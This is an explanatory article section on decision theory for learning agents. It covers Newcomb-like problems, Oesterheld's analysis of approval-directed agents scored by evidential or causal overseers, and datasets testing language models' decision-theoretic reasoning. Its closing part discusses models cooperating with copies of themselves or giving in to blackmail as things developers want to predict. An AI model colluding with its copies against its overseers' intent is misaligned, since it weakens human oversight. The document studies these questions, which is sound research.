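Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, later studied such problems for value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each act brings and choose using those estimates. Such work can predict what a system will do, but it can't show that the system chooses rationally, because a causal theorist can say that the learner has mistaken a correlation for an effect of its act.

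### When the overseer's theory takes over

The learner above receives its winnings directly, but in practice a person or another program often decides how much reward a system gets. Oesterheld's 2019 paper, which he wrote partly at FRI, covers this case. An approval-directed agent chooses the act that will earn it the highest score from an overseer. The overseer bases the score on how much utility she expects the act to bring, and she can calculate this in two ways. If a is the act, o is what she observes, e is any private information she has and U is the utility of what happens in the world, she awards one of these scores:

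- Evidential overseer: E(U | e, a, o)
- Causal overseer: E(U | e, do(a), o)

The agent then maximises its expected score, R, using either E(R | a) or E(R | do(a)). The whole system therefore contains two decision theories, which may conflict. Oesterheld showed that the outcome depends on what the overseer sees.

Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent has won, she learns nothing more about the result from the agent's choice, so both kinds of overseer give the same score. The agent is then trying to win money, and its own decision theory determines what it does.

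An overseer who sees only the act has to estimate the winnings. An evidential overseer awards a score of 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because this causes it to get a higher score. A causal overseer who thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty awards 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes.

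| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| EDT | CDT | One-boxes | Two-boxes |
| EDT | EDT | One-boxes | One-boxes |

The overseer's theory would also decide whether such an agent cooperates with distant civilisations, since the overseer can't observe what they do.

A causal overseer who sees only the act agrees that, after the agent has taken both boxes, the conditional expectation is the best estimate of its winnings. But if she awards that score, she trains the agent to take one box. To train it to take both boxes, as she thinks it should, she has to award a score she knows is an inaccurate estimate.

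Designers who want the overseer's decision theory to settle such questions should therefore have her score each act before she learns anything new about the world. This will make the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If she looks at both the act and its results, the designers need to give her and the agent the same decision theory.

Oesterheld assumed that the agent faces a single decision, which can be a choice of policy, and that it already has a model of the world. He also left out purely logical dependence, such as the dependence between two copies of a program. He expected his results to carry over if one added logical nodes to the causal graph, but he did not study FDT agents directly.

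### Asking language models

Language models learn from human writing as well as from rewards, and researchers can ask them about Newcomb-like problems in words. On 16 December 2024, Oesterheld announced a dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in such problems. On 12 November 2025, he released a first version of a dataset on conceptual reasoning.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models choose the same answer to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34.1% of the time.

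The set contains questions about capability and questions about attitude. One capability question is whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask. The answer can depend on her decision theory, because a mask, like the blindfold, helps an ordinary evidential agent but not a functional one.

One attitude question is what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The answer can distinguish evidential and functional agents from causal ones, but not from each other. Another is whether waking up late causes heart attacks if a gene causes both. An evidential theorist can answer "no", since EDT does not treat every correlation as a cause. To tell whether a model favours EDT or FDT, researchers would need cases in which the two theories disagree, such as XOR blackmail or the Coin Flip Creation problem.

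Two models may often agree because they learned the same answers from the same texts, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they reason in the same way. Cooperation between similar models also doesn't show which decision theory they follow, if any. A model might cooperate because it treats its choice as evidence about the other's, because it reasons that both run the same function, or because it has learned to cooperate with everyone.

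Even if the most capable models consistently preferred one theory, this would be weak evidence that the theory is correct, because their training texts include the philosophical debate and their developers reward some kinds of answers over others. But if models' answers match what they do when something is at stake, developers can use those answers to predict which models will cooperate with their copies or give in to blackmail.
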